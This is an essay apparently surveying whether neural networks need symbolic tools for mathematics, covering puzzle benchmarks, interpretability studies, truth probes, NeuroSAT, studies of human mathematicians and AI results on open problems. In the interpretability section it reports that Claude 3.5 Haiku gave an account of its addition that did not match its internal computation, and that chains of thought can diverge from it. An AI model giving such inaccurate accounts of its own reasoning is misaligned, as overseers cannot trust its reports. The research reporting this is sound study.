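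In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) made two main objections. The first was about output limits. At roughly 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, and some models wrote that they were stopping to avoid a very long answer. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote correct ones, though he ran only a few trials. The second objection was that the river crossings with six or more pairs and a three-person boat have no solution, so the models had received zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

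In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible crossings and the largest Hanoi puzzles. They pointed out that the other failures occurred well within the output limits. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, and with ten disks, within about the first 100. They also rejected asking models to write a program as a test, because the standard solution is probably in the training data and writing it down may require no reasoning.

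Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the experiments with Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that each side was partly right. The model reliably solved river crossings with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, but often failed with five pairs and a boat for three, a version with very few solutions. On the Tower of Hanoi it still struggled at around eight disks, even when the researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so output limits did not fully explain the failures.

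These failures matter less for mathematics than the paper's title suggests. A mathematician who understands why the method works can prove in a few lines that it solves the puzzle for any number of disks, but would probably still make a mistake writing out the 1,023 moves for ten disks. Long calculations are therefore a poor test of whether a network can find proofs, though they are a good reason to give it a computer.

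Newer models solve harder problems before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on nine kinds of puzzle at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro reliably solved most of them up to the fifth or sixth level, while weaker models typically began to fail between the first and third levels on the harder tasks. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports a more severe limit on problems that need very long chains of reasoning. Without tools, OpenAI's Sol and Anthropic's Opus each solved 3 of 100 problems at a depth of 127, and almost none at 255. A model that could write and run code solved 44 of 50 problems in one test.

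By November 2026, length was no longer always the obstacle. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) had models navigate 50 visual mazes step by step. GPT-6 Astra solved 11 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 7, while no earlier model solved more than 4. Path length explained less than 2% of the variation in the models' progress. Switches and gates caused the most trouble, because the models assumed that unfamiliar objects followed familiar conventions. This resembles the failures that GSM-Symbolic tested for, although solving a visual maze is very different from writing a mathematical proof.

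### Symbolic tools in training

A model that uses no symbolic tool during a test may still have learned from one. Two language models could each write a correct proof in prose after very different training. One might have learned from human-written proofs and another network's grades, while the other might have been trained by attempting millions of problems in Lean, as AlphaProof was, before learning to write prose. An examiner who sees only the proofs cannot tell which model had which training.

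The Decoder's *AI Math Olympiad wins revive the debate over symbols* notes that both gold-medal systems at the 2025 olympiad reportedly solved the problems in natural language alone, but that tools such as verifiers may have played a part in their training. That possibility is the main difficulty in using the olympiad as evidence about hybrids. Lampinen, who took the result as a sign that strict symbolic structure is unnecessary, may be right about the contest, but the result does not establish that the systems became good at mathematics without symbolic help.

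Symbolic programs can also be part of training in less obvious ways. A program may compare a model's final answer with the correct one, or run code the model writes and reward the model if the code works. Such programs apply explicit rules and give the network feedback when it is wrong, though they do not check a proof line by line. If any such use in training makes a model a hybrid, there may be no purely neural language models left to test.

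How much this matters depends on the claim. Hinton holds that a network can learn to reason without a built-in symbolic partner, which allows it to train with a symbolic system as long as it later works without one. The olympiad results are strong evidence for this claim if the companies described the contest conditions accurately. Belle and Marcus, however, count training with logical rules as neuro-symbolic, so the success of a model that had practised with Lean would also support their side.

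DeepSeekMath-V2 is better evidence for the stronger claim that a network can learn to write proofs without a formal checker even in training. Its published rewards for proofs came from learned graders, which were first trained on human scores. But the prover was built on a language model already trained on mathematics and code, and Shao and colleagues do not fully describe that earlier training. They also did not train a comparable model with Lean, so their results do not show whether a formal checker would have helped.

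One network that writes correct proofs without tools is enough to establish Hinton's claim that networks can do so, whereas failures show only that the networks tested had not learned how. Models of the same general kind exceeded the low scores of early 2025 within months, although those scores had looked like strong evidence of a limit. However, scores obtained without tools cannot support Hinton's further claim that a network gains nothing from a symbolic partner. Testing that claim requires comparing the same model with and without tools, and on long calculations the tools helped enormously.

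A different experiment is needed to test whether training with Lean improves a network's own reasoning. Researchers could make two copies of a language model with a known training history and train them on the same problems with the same amount of computing. One copy would learn from Lean's proof checks and the other from a learned grader. Both would then write prose proofs for new problems, without tools, for human experts to mark. If the copy trained with Lean did clearly better, symbolic checking would have improved the network's own reasoning. If the two did equally well, Lean would still be useful for checking finished proofs, but there would be less reason to think that networks need it to learn.

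## What networks compute inside when they do mathematics

Researchers can also study a network's calculations directly, because they can record every number in it while it runs. The hard part is working out what the numbers mean. So far, researchers have explained a few small networks in detail and some of what happens inside language models.

### Reading and altering a network's activity

At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of up to several thousand numbers, which researchers call its activity. They can read this activity with a probe, a simple formula fitted to labelled examples. A probe for truth might multiply each number by a weight and add the results, with weights chosen so that true statements give a positive total. Another method splits the activity into features, patterns that appear whenever the text concerns some recognisable thing, such as Texas.

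Successfully reading information from a network's activity shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter the activity and check whether the output changes as they predicted. They can delete a pattern of activity, or replace it with one recorded while the network was processing a different text.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas were active and it answered "Austin". When they suppressed these features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the intermediate fact that Dallas is in Texas, although it also had a more direct association between Dallas and Austin.

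The method has serious limits. It analyses a substitute network of 30 million features that imitates the original imperfectly, and it does not explain how the original's attention patterns arise. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried and published the successes, so their examples are good evidence that certain mechanisms exist, but not that they are typical.

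### Addition modulo 113

A much smaller network allows a fuller explanation. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. For example, 70 + 60 is 130, which is 17 past a full turn, so the answer is 17.

The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest, so it had evidently memorised its examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such late improvement grokking.

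Nanda and colleagues worked out the method that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number a into the waves cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each k, the two values are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Adding 1 to a moves the point k/113 of a full turn.
2. It combines the waves for a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and a similar one for sines. This gives the point for a + b. Passing 113 needs no special treatment, because 113 steps always bring the point back to where it started.
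3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five values of k. The answer with the highest score wins.

The table shows some of the scores for 70 + 60, with all five waves weighted equally. In the trained network, the weights differ somewhat.

| Possible answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
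| 17 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

When c is 17, a + b − c is 113, so every wave is at its peak. One wave would hardly be enough to identify the answer, because the wave for k = 14 is almost as high at c = 25 as at c = 17. But some of the other waves are lower at c = 25, so its total is much lower. No wrong answer has a total above 2.59.

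The researchers tested this account by deleting waves from the network's activity. Without the five key frequencies, its answers were no better than chance. When they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it did slightly better than it had with nothing deleted. Its error also fell when they replaced its scores with ones calculated from the formula. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric method in an image-generating network that does the addition with pictures in place of numbers.

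The network outputs only an answer, but someone who knows its method can prove that the method works. No cosine is greater than 1, and because 113 is prime, each of these cosines equals 1 only when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, that is, when c is the right answer. The proof applies to the formula, which the trained network only approximates. The problem is small enough to check the network itself by testing all 12,769 pairs.

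Nanda and colleagues found that the general method developed steadily while accuracy on new pairs was still low. Accuracy jumped only later, as training removed the memorised answers. Before the jump, an examiner relying only on test scores would have wrongly concluded that the network was just memorising.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along two pathways at once. One adds a number near 36 to a number near 60 and gets a rough sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It contains a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, giving a last digit of 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer.

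This method works only if the estimate is within 5 of the true sum. If it were further off, the model could give an answer that had the correct last digit but was wrong by 10. Ordinary column addition avoids this error because it works out every digit exactly.

The addition-table feature is more general than a memorised answer to one sum. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a list of academic references, where the model used addition, without being asked to, to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the sum is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year became 1998.

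The researchers then asked the model how it had found 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's activity. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and that its ability to add developed separately as training adjusted its connection strengths.

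The explanation justifies the answer of 95 but misdescribes how the model reached it. A reader can likewise check a model's proof without knowing how the model found it, but cannot treat the proof as a record of the model's reasoning. Nor is a textbook explanation evidence that the model uses the textbook method.

The model gave this explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can contribute to the calculation. But it may be incomplete, because the model also does unwritten work before each word, as it did with Dallas and Texas. Lindsey and colleagues describe other cases in which a chain of thought did not match the model's internal computation.

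### Solutions behind a one-word answer

A network may have found an explanation for its answer even if it doesn't give one. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), Selsam, Lamm and colleagues, including Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, trained a network called NeuroSAT to predict whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of "true" or "false" for its variables makes the whole formula true.

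Take this formula:

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q) and (p or not q)

The formula is unsatisfiable, because each of the four choices for p and q makes one of the brackets false. If the last bracket is changed to "(p or q)", the formula becomes satisfiable, with p false and q true. NeuroSAT trained on millions of formulas, in pairs that, like these two, differed by a single "not". The formulas had up to 40 letters, and the largest had about 200 brackets. The only label for each formula was whether it was satisfiable.

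On new formulas with 40 letters, NeuroSAT was right 85% of the time. Before answering "yes", it typically gave a low-confidence "no", then switched suddenly to a high-confidence "yes". At that moment its activity split into two clusters, one for the letters and negated letters that should be true and one for those that should be false. The researchers did not know which cluster was which, so they tried both possibilities and recovered a correct solution for 70% of the satisfiable formulas. NeuroSAT had answered "yes" to 73% of them, so the researchers could recover a solution for nearly every correct "yes".

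NeuroSAT learned to search for solutions without being shown any or asked for one, because finding a solution was a good way to judge correctly whether a formula was satisfiable. It could also search for longer than it had in training. With four times as many rounds of calculation, it solved a quarter of the satisfiable formulas with 200 letters. It also solved 85% of a set of satisfiable formulas that encoded graph puzzles, such as colouring a graph with a few colours.

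NeuroSAT had no similar evidence for its "no" answers. One successful choice of true or false for each letter proves that a formula is satisfiable, but a proof that it is unsatisfiable has to rule out every choice. With 40 letters, there are more than a trillion. Conventional solvers can rule them out systematically, but NeuroSAT did not search systematically, so "no" meant only that it had not found a solution yet. For this reason, it wrongly answered "no" for 27% of the satisfiable formulas.

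Selsam and colleagues trained a second version on formulas whose contradictions came from just three small patterns. One pattern encodes the claim that three pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only two holes. This version classified every test formula correctly, and its activity usually revealed which letters were involved in the contradiction. A conventional solver could use this information to build a proof more quickly. But the researchers thought the network had probably memorised the three patterns, and saw no evidence that it had learned a general method for proving formulas unsatisfiable.

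NeuroSAT was far less reliable than conventional solvers, and its designers had helped it by building the network so that renaming the variables could not affect its answer. When they tried a more general type of network on the same task, it did no better than guessing, even on its training examples. Still, the experiment clearly shows that a system that outputs only verdicts can have reasons for them.

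### Probes for truth and correctness

NeuroSAT's solutions were easy to check by substituting them into the formula. It is harder to tell whether a language model internally represents statements as true or false. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that a single direction in a model's activations, meaning one weighted sum of them, separated true statements from false ones and often worked on new topics.

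Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest why such a truth direction might develop. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear together, as do false ones, so a model can predict the next words better if it tracks which kind it is reading. In their small artificial example, a network first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false. If truth directions in large models have the same origin, they reflect what is presented as true in the training text, and would be poor evidence about an unproved conjecture.

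A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with truth in its training examples. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes with a program that uses only the wording of a statement. A probe trained on statements about cities, some of them negated, was at least 96% accurate on negated statements about Spanish translations, where the wording-only program did no better than chance. But when a probe trained on "larger than" statements was tested on "smaller than" ones, its accuracy was 55% in one model and 7% in a smaller one, which means it got nearly everything backwards in the smaller model. It had most likely learned to detect whether the first number was bigger.

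In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The scores below are for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Each score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on | Score |
|---|---|---|
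| "Paris is in France" | "Paris is not in Australia", early layers | about 0 |
| Sums with one operation | Simple statements about cities | 0.96 |
| Counting cities in a list of two | Counting cities in a list of five | 0.57 |
| Counting cities in a list of five | The same task | 0.82 |
| Sums with two operations | Sums with three operations | below 0.65 |

The reversal on negated statements disappeared in the middle layers, so a researcher who examined only one layer could easily reach the wrong conclusion. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise argues that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe, though it counts any score above 0.5 as success. The failures on longer calculations matter more for mathematics, but they may have occurred simply because these fairly small models did not work out the sums. Poulis and colleagues did not check the models'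 own answers, so their results cannot rule this out.

Probes have done little better at finding mistakes in long solutions. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on hard mathematics problems. To find where an attempt went wrong, they restarted the model from many points in its chain of thought and counted how often it still reached the right answer. In some failed attempts, the model had a reasonable chance of success until a particular step, such as a sign error, and a chance close to zero afterwards.

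A probe could partly predict whether the final answer was right. It ranked a correct attempt above an incorrect one 81% of the time, but a program that used only features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work, did so 77% or 78% of the time. In the larger model, the probe rated 81% of the attempts that failed because of a single step as more likely right than wrong. No single probe located that step more accurately than a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length alone.

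A model may still represent its mistakes in a way that simple probes cannot detect, but these results show that current probes cannot replace checking a proof.

### Learned symbols or good approximations

The strongest evidence that networks use something like symbols comes from tasks in which the particular words do not matter. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two short sequences of random words and the start of a third. The sequences in each problem followed either an ABA or an ABB pattern. After "lamp river lamp" and "stone cup stone", for example, "fish door" should continue with "fish". The model was right 95% of the time.

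The researchers traced the answer through three groups of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another:

1. In the early layers, heads compare the words in each example. They find that the third matches the first, and mark it as an "A" whatever the word is.
2. In the middle layers, other heads use the pattern of A's and B's to predict that the next item is an A.
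3. In the later layers, a third group finds the word that plays the part of A in the new sequence, which is "fish".

To test the first stage, they used pairs of problems in which the same word was an A in one and a B in the other. Copying the heads' activity from one problem to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other rule. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. The researchers had to disable almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to do as much damage.

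McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for symbolic structure in arithmetic, logic, computer code and English grammar. They proposed that a network stores a structure as a sum of pairs, each joining an item to its position. "Cats chase dogs" becomes cats-as-subject plus chase-as-verb plus dogs-as-object, so it differs from "dogs chase cats". They replaced the language model GPT-OSS's own activity for the whole problem with values computed from an equation of this form. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any of six tasks.

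The researchers could also edit one item at a time. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. When they subtracted the pattern for 3 in its position and added the pattern for 8, the model answered −34, as if the problem had been −2 + 8 × −4. Edits of this type worked about 98% of the time, and the average over 31 types of edit was 90%.

One reading of these results is that networks learn to implement symbols. They have variables, separate items from positions, and can apply the same rule to words in arrangements they have never seen. This would fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's view that a network capable of systematic thought merely implements a symbolic system. It would also count against the claim that programmers must build symbols in, since nobody designed these mechanisms.

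The other reading is that networks succeed by using approximations to symbols. Yang and colleagues favour this description of their own results, because the activity that marked a word as an A also contained traces of the word itself, which a true variable would not. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from a language model's activity. On complex sentences, it did better when they replaced the model's actual activity with the activity predicted by their equation. They conclude that the language models have a symbolic structure but realise it imperfectly. The network that added modulo 113 also had a lower error when the exact formula replaced its own scores.

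The approximate reading seems better, and it explains why a network can follow a rule most of the time and still be affected by irrelevant details. But an approximation can be extremely close. Computers store symbols as voltages that are never exactly right, yet this causes almost no errors because the circuits correct small deviations at every step. Whether a network can carry out a long proof reliably depends on whether its deviations stay small or build up, and neither study tested this.

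How closely a network approximates symbols depends on its training. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the ABA and ABB rules and measured how often swapping the internal marks for A and B changed the answer to the other rule's answer. With a vocabulary of 100 words, this happened only 5% of the time when the networks first reached 95% accuracy, so they must have been using some statistical shortcut. With 500 words or more, it happened nearly every time. With 100 words, training on ten rules instead of two raised the figure from 5% to 95%, and training for much longer also eventually raised it sharply.

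The type of network mattered much less. Even a simple network without attention reached 100%, though it needed about twice as much training as a transformer. Like Llama3-70B, the networks learned to mark words as A or B, but they applied the rule differently.

The shortcuts were hard to detect from ordinary test scores. In another experiment, Li and Webb trained networks on 100 words, each of which always served as A or always as B. These networks solved new problems of the same kind almost perfectly. They failed when the researchers swapped the A words with the B words, although the rule had not changed.

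## Studies of people doing mathematics

Both sides of the debate about hybrids appeal to human reasoning. Hinton points out that brains are networks, while Fodor and Pylyshyn inferred from how people think that the mind contains symbols. Neither argument relied much on studies of people doing mathematics.

### What mathematicians report

In 1908 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré described a discovery he had made nearly thirty years earlier. He had been studying a new family of functions, then went on a field trip and stopped thinking about them. As he stepped onto a bus, he suddenly realised that the transformations behind these functions were the same as those of non-Euclidean geometry. Nothing in his earlier thoughts seemed to have led to the idea. He felt certain of it at once, but checked it when he got home.

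Jacques Hadamard collected more such accounts for a book published in 1945. Most of the mathematicians he asked said they thought in vague images, without words or algebraic signs. Albert Einstein told him that words did not seem to play any part in his thinking. But George Birkhoff pictured algebraic symbols and worked with them in his head, and George Pólya sometimes used words.

Lampinen quotes Paul Cohen's advice to forget formal language while thinking. The advice comes from *The Discovery of Forcing* (Cohen, 2002), a lecture about how Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. Cohen had just explained that a machine can verify proofs written in the formal language, and he adds that one must check for errors at the very end. His account fits both Hinton's view of how people find proofs and Belle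 and Marcus's view of how proofs should be checked.

These accounts are weak evidence about how the mind works. People often give them long after the event, and *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing* questions how true the famous ones are. It also describes a theory that insights come from unconscious work, which a person cannot monitor. If that theory is right, Poincaré could accurately report that he was unaware of any preparation, but not that there was none. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition when its activity showed a different one, and people's explanations of their own thinking need similar caution.

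Researchers can avoid relying on memory by filming mathematicians at work. For *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025) recorded mathematicians working alone at blackboards on problems from the Putnam competition. In 14 sessions, the researchers counted 4,653 shifts of attention from one equation or diagram to another, and 27 moments when a mathematician announced an insight with words such as "Oh I see!"

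They measured how surprising each shift was, given the person's recent behaviour, as −log₂ P, where P is the shift's probability. A shift with probability 1/2 scores 1, and one with probability 1/16 scores 4. The shifts became less predictable before an insight, so insights that seemed to come from nowhere had visible precursors. The cause is uncertain. Scientific American notes that an idea already forming may have led people to connect different parts of the board, or frustration may have led them to search the board until they found an idea.

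### Mathematicians in a brain scanner

In *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, Amalric and Dehaene (2016) investigated whether advanced mathematics depends on the brain's language areas. They used functional MRI, which estimates brain activity from changes in the blood supply, to scan 15 professional mathematicians and 15 humanities specialists with the same level of education.

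Each person heard 72 mathematical statements and 18 about nature or history. One of the mathematical statements was "A finite left-invariant measure over a compact group is bi-invariant." After each statement, the person had four seconds to think and then pressed a button for "true", "false" or "meaningless". Guessing would give a score of about 33%.

| Group | Mathematical statements | Other statements |
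|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 63% | 65% |
| Humanities specialists | 37% | 64% |

The humanities specialists could sometimes tell that a mathematical statement was meaningless, but they could not distinguish true ones from false ones.

When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose on both sides of the brain in parts of the parietal lobe, the lower temporal lobe and the prefrontal cortex. Algebra, analysis, geometry and topology all activated these areas. Simple sums and the sight of numerals also activated them in both groups. Language areas were active while people listened to the statements, but contributed little while they thought about the mathematics. Difficulty does not explain the pattern, because easy mathematical statements activated the areas more than hard statements about other subjects. *On the role of visual experience in mathematical development* (Amalric,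 Denghien and Dehaene, 2018) reports a similar network in blind mathematicians, so the network can develop without sight.

The scans don't show how the network develops. Amalric and Dehaene allow that language may help children acquire mathematical concepts even if adult experts no longer need it for this task. The neuroscientist Daniel Ansari, quoted in Scientific American's *How Does a Mathematician's Brain Differ from That of a Mere Mortal?*, says it is unclear whether expertise changes how people do arithmetic or is built on arithmetic. He suggests teaching advanced mathematics to beginners and studying how their brains change. Short tasks may also be misleading. According to *Math on cortex*, researchers still disagree about the role of the areas that process meaning, which may depend on how long and complex the task is.

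The results count against the theory that advanced mathematics is an extension of language, but they do not show whether the brain does mathematics with symbols or patterns. Symbols do not have to be words. Lean manipulates symbols without using English, and the mental symbols that Fodor proposed were not words of any spoken language. A scan also shows where the brain is active but not what calculation it is doing. Each measurement here covered a cube of brain 1.5 millimetres wide, which contains many thousands of neurons. Researchers could identify how a small neural network adds modulo 113 only because they could read and alter individual numbers inside it.

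The task also required participants only to judge statements, not to prove them. People may judge a statement in four seconds by recognising patterns but prove it over several days in some other way.

The scans also do not show that language models are unsuited to mathematics, because a network does not have to divide up the work the way a brain does.

### Do mathematicians agree about proofs?

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians whether an argument in undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. They disagreed substantially, which would be unusual if competent mathematicians all checked proofs by running the same built-in logical procedure. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument, and mathematicians who rejected it were more confident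 than those who accepted it.

The following argument illustrates how experts can disagree about a few lines. For every k except −1, the area under the curve tᵏ between 1 and x is

(xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1).

As k approaches −1, this expression approaches ln x. Therefore the area under the curve 1/t between 1 and x is ln x.

The conclusion is true. When x is 2 and k is −0.99, for example, the expression is about 0.6956, while ln 2 is about 0.6931. But the argument assumes that if the curves approach 1/t, the areas under them must approach the area under 1/t. This is true here but false for some other families of curves. Mathematicians might disagree about whether the step is routine or a gap. Lean would not accept the argument until somebody had justified the step.

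Everyone may therefore follow the logic equally well and disagree only about how much detail a proof needs. People who find a gap are also understandably more confident, since they can point to it, while those who find none may have missed one.

Disagreement is also less common than the 2013 study alone might suggest. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians to evaluate five arguments. The mathematicians largely agreed on typical proofs. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, but they regarded both as unusual and knew that colleagues might judge them differently.

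Mathematicians can also agree about qualities that nobody has defined precisely. In *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues (2021) had 38 mathematicians compare several proofs of the same proposition and found extremely high agreement about which proofs explained it best. This supports Pantsar's suggestion that some mathematical judgement is a skill people learn from examples, although the agreement could also come from a shared rule that nobody has yet written down.

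### Logic and belief

Whether an argument is valid depends only on its form, but people's judgments of validity are influenced by its content. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) gives two arguments with the same form. In one, all students read and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. In the other, all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both are invalid, because the readers in the second premise may not include any students. People are much more likely to accept the first, because its conclusion is believable. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

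Another test is the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

The answer is D and 7. A D on the back of the 7 would break the rule, but nothing on the back of the 3 could. Most people correctly choose D and leave out F, but they tend to choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16". Training in mathematics helps, but in one earlier study even academic mathematicians solved fewer than half of the abstract versions.

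Lampinen and colleagues gave new versions of such problems to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. People and models both judged syllogisms more accurately when belief and logic agreed. On the Wason task, people did no better overall than if they had chosen two cards at random, which gives the right pair one time in six. The slowest 15%, who took more than 80 seconds, did better than chance on the realistic rules but not on the arbitrary ones. Simple inferences were easier, and when told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, most people and models correctly concluded that seas are smaller than puddles.

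These results do not fit the simplest theory of a built-in logic engine, in which the mind extracts the form of every argument and applies exact rules to it. A more careful version could still fit if people use the engine only with effort or make mistakes when translating a problem into logical form. Psychologists based the division between fast intuition and slow reasoning partly on these errors.

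The language model results weaken that argument for two separate systems, because a single network reasoned well on some problems and followed belief on others. But they do not show that people have only one system, since the models may have copied human mistakes from their training text. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also suggest that people and models might each learn to use familiar content because it is an efficient strategy when most of what they encounter is believable.

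### Learning clock arithmetic

In an earlier study of how people learn abstract mathematics, *Different presentations of a mathematical concept can support learning in complementary ways*, Lampinen and McClelland (2017) taught adults about cyclic groups. These work like the clock arithmetic that a network learned modulo 113. In the group of order 6, for instance, 4 + 4 = 2. The inverse of a number is the number you add to it to get 0, so the inverse of 2 is 4, because 2 + 4 = 6, which becomes 0.

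The researchers ran three online experiments with 100, 150 and 300 people. Some learned the operation as arithmetic and others by moving an arrow around a hexagon. In the last two experiments, a third group learned both methods. Everyone then had to apply the same ideas to a group of order 9 and finally to a group of unspecified order n.

Most participants learned the operation easily and could use it in the new group. They got about 75% of the questions about inverses right, but only about a third of them could give the general formula, n − x. Participants also did poorly on general true-or-false questions about which numbers can produce the whole group by repeated addition. In Infinite Faculty, Lampinen describes performance on the formal questions as near chance.

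The arithmetic group found most inverses more accurately than the hexagon group, but did much worse on the inverse of 0, which is 0. More than three-quarters of the wrong answers gave the order of the mathematical group, 6 or 9. Lampinen and McClelland suggest that people had noticed that subtracting x from the order n usually gives the inverse of x, and had applied this shortcut to 0, the one case where it fails. The researchers accepted the formula n − x as correct despite this exception.

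People can therefore learn a procedure without being able to state the general rule behind it, much as a network can. But most participants had little mathematical training, and the experiment took about an hour. It shows that formal reasoning does not come automatically, but not what people can achieve after years of practice. The third of participants who found the formula had already made some progress.

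### Paper, chalk and machines

Professional mathematicians make many of these errors but still prove long theorems, partly because they write things down. In the blackboard study, the mathematicians constantly moved between equations and diagrams. A person who writes down a syllogism can draw overlapping circles for its terms and look for a counterexample, instead of judging whether the conclusion sounds right.

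Mathematicians' reliance on writing gives some support for combining networks with symbols. But a blackboard, unlike Lean, does not check the steps written on it. The mathematician still has to apply every rule, so working on a blackboard resembles a language model's chain of thought more closely than it resembles a hybrid with a proof checker.

Evidence about people also cannot determine the best design for a machine, because a machine may avoid human weaknesses by other means. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a hybrid system that translates each sentence of a syllogism into a logical formula and gives the formulas to the symbolic prover Prover9. A conclusion's believability cannot affect the prover's result, although the translation can still go wrong.

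Some language models show almost none of this bias, even without a prover. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms and measured how much accuracy fell when logic and belief conflicted, compared with when they agreed. The gap averaged 10.8 percentage points and reached 46.9 in one of the weaker models, but it was under 2 points in the best ones. The measure is imperfect because it counts conclusions made of nonsense words as unbelievable. Still, the results show that a network can learn from human writing without keeping all of people's biases.

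## AI proofs of open problems in 2025 and 2026

A network that solves an olympiad problem may have been trained on a similar solution. This is less likely with an open problem, because nobody has published a solution. In 2025 the results were still modest. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a standard method from 1969. By November 2026 AI systems had settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics.

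None of these results came from a controlled experiment. Companies chose the problems and decided what to publish. Unlike AlphaGeometry's designers, they did not remove one part of a system to measure its effect. How much each result shows about neural networks depends on what people contributed and how the proof was checked.

| Result | What the network did | What people did | Form of the argument | Check |
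|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved, May 2026 | An OpenAI model found the construction and the proof | Posed the problem and wrote a companion paper | Prose | Outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved, July 2026 | Claude Fable did work that led to the counterexample | Akhil Mathew prompted the question, and Levent Alpöge used the model | A formula | Direct calculation, repeated in Lean and Isabelle |
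| Navier–Stokes problem solved, September 2026 | About 10,000 agents found a proof | Chose the problem and launched the agents; other contributions are in dispute | Prose, then Lean | Lean |
| Unique Games Conjecture proved, October 2026 | An OpenAI model found a proof | Posed the problem | Prose and Lean | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis proved, November 2026 | Claude developed and wrote the proof | Alpöge guided it for months | Lean only | Lean and several independent checkers |

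### Unit distances

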